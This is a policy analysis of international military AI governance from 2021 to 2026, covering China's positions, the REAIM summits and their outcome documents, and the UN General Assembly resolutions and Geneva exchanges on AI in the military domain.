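### China's record from 2021 to 2026

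China called for rules on military AI before the REAIM summits began. In December 2021 it presented a position paper on the subject to a review conference of the CCW, the convention under which the Geneva talks are held. Its envoy, Li Song, said that China opposed the use of AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The position paper also covered law and ethics, technical safety, research, risk control and international cooperation.

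In February 2023 China agreed to the Call to Action, while recommending that governments work through the United Nations. That October President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a general statement of how China thinks governments should manage AI. It calls on all countries, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly. China did not join the Political Declaration when the United States relaunched it in November.

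China did send a delegation to Seoul. According to the Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), Ma Shengkun, a Foreign Ministry arms control official, told the summit that countries should respect each other's security concerns, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race. He also encouraged them to strengthen risk assessment and training. Chinese researchers took part separately. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on military AI with experts from institutions including Peking University, the US company Anthropic and the UN's disarmament research institute (CISS, 2024).

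A day after the summit, a Chinese television reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about China's participation. Spokesperson Mao Ning listed the principles the delegation had presented and promised that China would remain "open and constructive" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). She did not mention the Blueprint. The Global Times, a state newspaper, accused foreign media of having "hyped" China's refusal to endorse the document, but gave no reason for the refusal.

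A fuller account came in April 2025. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the United Nations, China set out five principles:

- **Prudence and responsibility.** States, especially major powers, should not use AI to pursue absolute military superiority or to harm the legitimate security interests of others.
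- **People first.** Humans bear ultimate responsibility and should keep the relevant weapon systems under their control.
- **AI for good.** Military AI should help to maintain peace, comply with international humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties.
- **Agile governance.** States should assess risks in advance, train personnel and limit proliferation, without hindering innovation or peaceful use.
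- **Multilateralism.** China supports a role for the United Nations.

Much of this is compatible with the Blueprint. The Chinese wording on weapons is stricter, since it requires human control where the Blueprint requires appropriate human involvement. However, the word "relevant" lets China decide which weapons it means. The main Chinese position missing from the Blueprint is the renunciation of absolute military superiority, which looks directed at the United States.

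Chinese officials have kept to this position since. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry urged countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and called for governance "based on broad consensus", according to a ministry readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China then declined to endorse the Pathways to Action. A month later, a Chinese defence spokesperson was asked about US pressure on technology companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI, and repeated that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called for a consensus-based framework with universal participation, according to Fudan University's *Chinese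 Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

### Stated and inferred reasons

China does not appear to have given an official reason for either refusal. The closest thing to one is its long-standing general preference for the United Nations and for consensus. That preference cannot explain the change between 2023 and 2024, because China agreed to the Call to Action, which also came from outside the United Nations. China also abstained on Resolution 80/23, so a UN setting does not guarantee its support.

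Outside observers have suggested reasons for China's decisions. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada thought that China had opted out of the Blueprint "likely for strategic reasons", which is probably true but hard to test. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, gave more specific reasons for the 2026 refusal in an account summarised by Geopolitechs. Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and saw nothing in the text to offset the advantage of countries that developed the technology first. Jin added that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. The Beijing Daily is an official newspaper, so Jin's account may well reflect the government's thinking, but it is not a government statement.

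| Possible reason | Who gives it | Status | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules should come from the UN, by consensus | Chinese officials | Stated, but as a general position | Partial, since China agreed to the 2023 text |
| The text would entrench the lead of Western countries | Jin | Inferred, for 2026 | Good, since officials make similar complaints about military superiority |
| China wants freedom to develop its own systems | Jin | Inferred, for 2026 | Good, since it stopped endorsing once the texts became more specific |
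| The nuclear sentence was unacceptable | Press coverage | Inferred, for 2024 | Weak as a full explanation |

Unlike the Call to Action, the Blueprint also acknowledges the Political Declaration by name. China may have been reluctant to endorse a text that gave legitimacy to a US-led initiative it had not joined. This is also an inference, and no Chinese official appears to have given this reason.

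### Did the nuclear sentence cause the refusal?

The nuclear explanation for China's refusal to sign became popular immediately. The headline of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) linked the refusal to the text's sentence on nuclear weapons, as did GZERO Media (2024). That sentence is half of one of the text's 20 points, which also cover autonomous weapons, targeting software and legal reviews.

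On 16 November 2024, less than ten weeks after the summit, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is therefore very unlikely that China refused the Blueprint because it wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

A narrower version of the guess is more plausible, that China may have been willing to promise that a person would make the final decision, but not that people would control every critical step that informs it. That would leave more room for AI in early warning, for example. The difference in wording is consistent with this, but no public evidence shows that Chinese diplomats objected to the word "informing".

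The nuclear sentence may have contributed to China's refusal in Seoul, but China probably had broader objections to the process. In 2026 it still declined to endorse the Pathways to Action, which did not contain the sentence. China was also less hostile to Resolution 80/23 than most other nuclear powers. It abstained, while France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, although according to RSIS its reasoning resembled theirs.

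### Money and follow-through

RSIS (2025) considered three parts of the Blueprint potentially important for future norms: human control of nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance. Putting them into practice would take money and follow-through, but the Blueprint has no budget, deadline or body responsible for checking progress. A small defence ministry that wants to review AI-enabled weapons, for example, needs lawyers and engineers who understand them. Point 16 promises cooperation on such skills but does not specify who will pay.

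Its defenders argued that a modest text was needed for broad participation. Giacomo Persi Paoli, of the UN's disarmament research institute, called it "an incremental step forward" and told Reuters that going too fast risked driving many countries away. Brekelmans said it was realistic to accept that "we will never have the whole world on board", though he conceded that governments still had to work out how to deal with those that did not comply. The modest text did not keep China's support, which weakens Persi Paoli's argument.

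South Korea followed up on its plan, announced in Seoul, to take the discussion to the UN General Assembly in October. On 24 December 2024, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. This moved part of the work into the forum that China says it prefers.

No dedicated fund appears to have been created for the capacity-building in point 16. The next REAIM summit was also delayed, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and did not take place until February 2026.

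## The A Coruña summit and the move to the United Nations

The organisers postponed the third REAIM summit from September 2025 to February 2026. In the meantime the Global Commission, the independent expert body announced at the Hague summit, published its report, *Responsible by Design*. South Korea launched the report on 24 September at a debate on AI that it had convened in the UN Security Council. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, that the launch helped keep the process active during the delay.

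### What the Global Commission recommended

The report makes five core recommendations, which Harjani and Liu (2026), in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, compare with the text that governments later agreed. States should:

- base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law;
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life cycle;
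- conclude a legally binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control;
- establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue;
- develop a central network of experts to spread knowledge and skills.

Governments took up the recommendations on law and national policy, which each can carry out at home. They left out the other three, which would require a treaty or new international bodies. Harjani and Liu, researchers at RSIS, were not surprised. Nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, and most governments are wary of paying for new institutions.

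The omission of the expert network is less clear-cut, because paragraph 24 of the summit text promotes regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which could serve some of the same functions. But it does not create a central body or provide funding.

### What the Pathways to Action asks for

Spain hosted the summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. REAIM published the outcome document, the Pathways to Action. Its first seven paragraphs explain the purpose of the process, and the other 21 contain practical requests.

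| Subject | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | Encourages states to develop procedures | Conduct reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| Testing | Promises further discussion | Write testing requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement, and link each system to the uses for which it passed |
| Training | Promises further discussion | Give personnel a structured training phase before they use a system in operations |
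| National oversight | Promises further discussion | Appoint a focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, and keep audit trails |
| Information sharing | Encourages exchanges of good practice | Share policies and methods for legal review and risk assessment, where national security allows |

An outsider could check some of these fairly easily, such as whether a defence ministry has a focal point for responsible AI or whether a procurement rule mentions testing.

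The Pathways to Action is also more useful on decision-support systems, which the Blueprint mainly listed as deserving attention. Paragraph 12 states that such systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The right degree of human involvement depends partly on the operational context, training and fatigue. But like the Blueprint, the text does not mention automation bias.

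Two other paragraphs partly fill a gap in the Political Declaration, which does not provide for any inquiry after a strike goes wrong. Paragraph 18 calls for incident reporting, and paragraph 20 calls for states to consider clear processes for after-action reviews and investigations, but neither calls for states to publish their findings.

The Pathways to Action contains no commitments, whereas endorsers of the Blueprint made three, mostly to keep talking. All of its requests fall under one phrase in paragraph 7, where the endorsers "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to carry them out. The Pathways to Action is therefore more specific than the Blueprint about what a responsible military would do, but a government that endorses it has not strictly promised to do any of it.

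Some of the requests are also tentative. States should "consider" risk assessments before deployment, for example, and "consider" arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

### Who endorsed it

Waldersee reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text on the closing day. Harjani and Liu counted 40 by 26 February. By July, the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) had 45 names, still 16 fewer than had endorsed the Blueprint.

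About two-thirds of the 45 endorsing countries are European. The others include Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Three nuclear-armed states (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom) endorsed the text, while the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel did not. It was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported.

Five members of the European Union are also missing: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five had endorsed the Political Declaration, and in December 2025 they co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI, so they evidently don't object to the subject. They are NATO members on the alliance's eastern side, which gives them particular reason to worry about both Russia and the reliability of American protection. None of them appears to have explained its decision publicly.

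### Why support fell

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu point to disputes over Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. They also think states lost momentum during the delay. A summit in September would have avoided the worst of the Greenland dispute, but the Trump administration was already in office by then, so the delay probably reduced allied support for the text without changing the US position.

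The content may have put off other governments. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to observe them. These concerns could plausibly explain the reluctance of a country that has no legal review procedure or is arming quickly, but they are a poor explanation for the United States, whose own policies already require testing, training and legal compliance.

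Horowitz and Kahn observed in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States and China sent substantially smaller delegations to A Coruña than to Seoul. This looks more like a sign of declining interest than a cause of it. But it could still have influenced other countries, since Horowitz and Kahn argue that countries unsure of their standing with the great powers find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose.

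The United States does not appear to have given an official reason for refusing to join the Pathways to Action. The closest it came was in November 2025, three months earlier, when it explained its vote against the UN resolution. It said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but that it welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI "outside the UN". REAIM is outside the UN, so this objection does not explain the refusal.

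Two passages in the text may help explain why the United States did not join. Paragraph 3 notes the resolution that the United States had just opposed. Paragraph 8 calls for compliance with international human rights law, which the US delegate had told the UN meeting was not relevant to the topic, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). But negotiators could probably have softened both passages if the administration had wanted to join. A general distaste for multilateral texts on AI is the simpler explanation, though it is also an inference.

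### The resolutions of 2024 and 2025

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started REAIM, had by then spent more than a year on a parallel effort at the UN General Assembly. Their first resolution, 79/239 of December 2024, affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024). The United States under President Biden voted for it, and Russia voted against.

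The resolution also asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. His June 2025 report drew on 49 submissions, only 31 of them from member states. A similar request on autonomous weapons the year before had attracted 73. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject, or less capacity to address it.

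Many submissions warned that the risks are greatest when AI supports decisions to use force. Governments generally wanted rules that focus on how armed forces use AI, not on the technology itself. The United States, in its submission, asked for "a realistic appraisal" instead of "fear and speculation over hypothetical capabilities". Guterres recommended that states move towards a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI.

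The second resolution, 80/58, was a small step in that direction, scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate called this a gradual approach and said that the sponsors did not presume "a fixed endpoint". The exchanges were also cheap, at an estimated cost of about $78,000. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

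The United States changed sides and voted against the resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the U.S. change to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China is in neither group, so it supported the resolution or did not vote.

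The objections came from several directions, as the transcript of the committee debate in November shows.

| State | Vote | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The resolution could lead to centralised global control over AI and over US forces |
| Russia | Against | "Responsible use" is a Western concept without general agreement, and the text exaggerates the risks of AI |
| Iran | Abstained | "Responsible application" is ambiguous, and it is too early to say that existing law fully applies |
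| India | For | Humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and India does not accept human rights obligations there |
| Mexico | For | States have not agreed on what "responsible" means, and the text resists clear references to human control |
| Egypt | For | The text should define human control and give priority to risks over opportunities |

Russia, Iran and Mexico rarely share the same goals in arms control, but all three objected to the word "responsible", the first word in REAIM's name. Mexico's criticism is the hardest for the sponsors to dismiss. Mexico wants stronger rules, and it complained that countries already using military AI were shaping the standards through talks among small groups of like-minded states.

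### The Geneva exchanges and what followed

The exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN gathering on the peace and security implications of military AI. The United States did not attend (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Arms Control Association, 2026).

The UN's disarmament office set aside an hour of the agenda for terminology, including terms as basic as "military domain", "artificial intelligence" and "data" (UNODA, 2026). More than three years after the Hague summit, governments still could not assume they meant the same things by these words.

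Many participants said that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves less time for informed human judgment, which raises the risk of escalation and civilian deaths. Speakers also described AI already in use, such as the Maven targeting system. Many participants insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Participants disagreed about the remedy. Proposals ranged from exchanges of information, through a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, to a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military domain* (2026) called for a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including in decision-support systems, until international rules and effective safeguards exist. Such a moratorium would cover Maven. Russia adamantly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely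 agreed only that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to consider next steps before the General Assembly met in the autumn.

On 30 October the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution that mandates structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. It was the third Dutch and South Korean resolution in three years, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun pointed out in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) that states have not yet agreed what they want either REAIM or the UN talks to produce. States are due to discuss this in the Geneva dialogues.

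### Whether REAIM still has a purpose

The Secretary-General's report records the view that initiatives outside the UN, while useful, risk fragmenting the field and could undermine more inclusive efforts. Small foreign ministries have a practical reason to worry about fragmentation, because the same few officials may have to cover REAIM, the General Assembly and the talks on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, called for coherence as the UN processes grow, partly to make the best use of limited resources.

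Harjani and Liu reject the suggestion that competition from the UN explains the low support in A Coruña. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions, which Harjani and Liu see as a way to bring ideas from the summits to a broader audience. The voting figures are consistent with this, and the UN does reach governments that REAIM does not. Brazil and Nigeria, for example, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution but are not on the list for the Pathways to Action. But common sponsorship does not answer Mexico's complaint that a small group wrote the vocabulary in advance, since the same group brought that vocabulary to the UN.

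If the UN provides the broad forum, REAIM needs a different role. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Kahn argue that middle powers should continue the summits without worrying about how much the great powers take part. They see REAIM as a bridge between diplomats, who often concentrate on restrictions, and armed forces that want to know how to use AI safely. They suggest it could take over some of the training and assistance that states began under the Political Declaration. This looks feasible, since Austria, Canada and Portugal, which led working groups under the Declaration, also endorsed the Pathways to Action.

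Harjani and Liu are more doubtful, at least about the format. They think that, after three outcome documents, a fourth summit may need to focus on putting safeguards into practice rather than on another such text. The two proposals are compatible. Endorsers could, for instance, use a summit to compare the legal review methods they have already invited one another to share, and to name the officials responsible for military AI in each government.

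The summits also give companies a role. In A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for the industry, with collaborators from Microsoft, Hitachi America and elsewhere. Blanchard and Bruun warn that such engagement can become undue influence over the rules. A summit devoted to implementation would depend even more on companies' advice, so governments would need enough expertise of their own to judge it.

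The Pathways to Action calls on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to strengthen links with industry, which suggests that its endorsers expected the series to continue. But the summit closed with no indication of another in 2027, and at the end of February it was still unclear who might host one.
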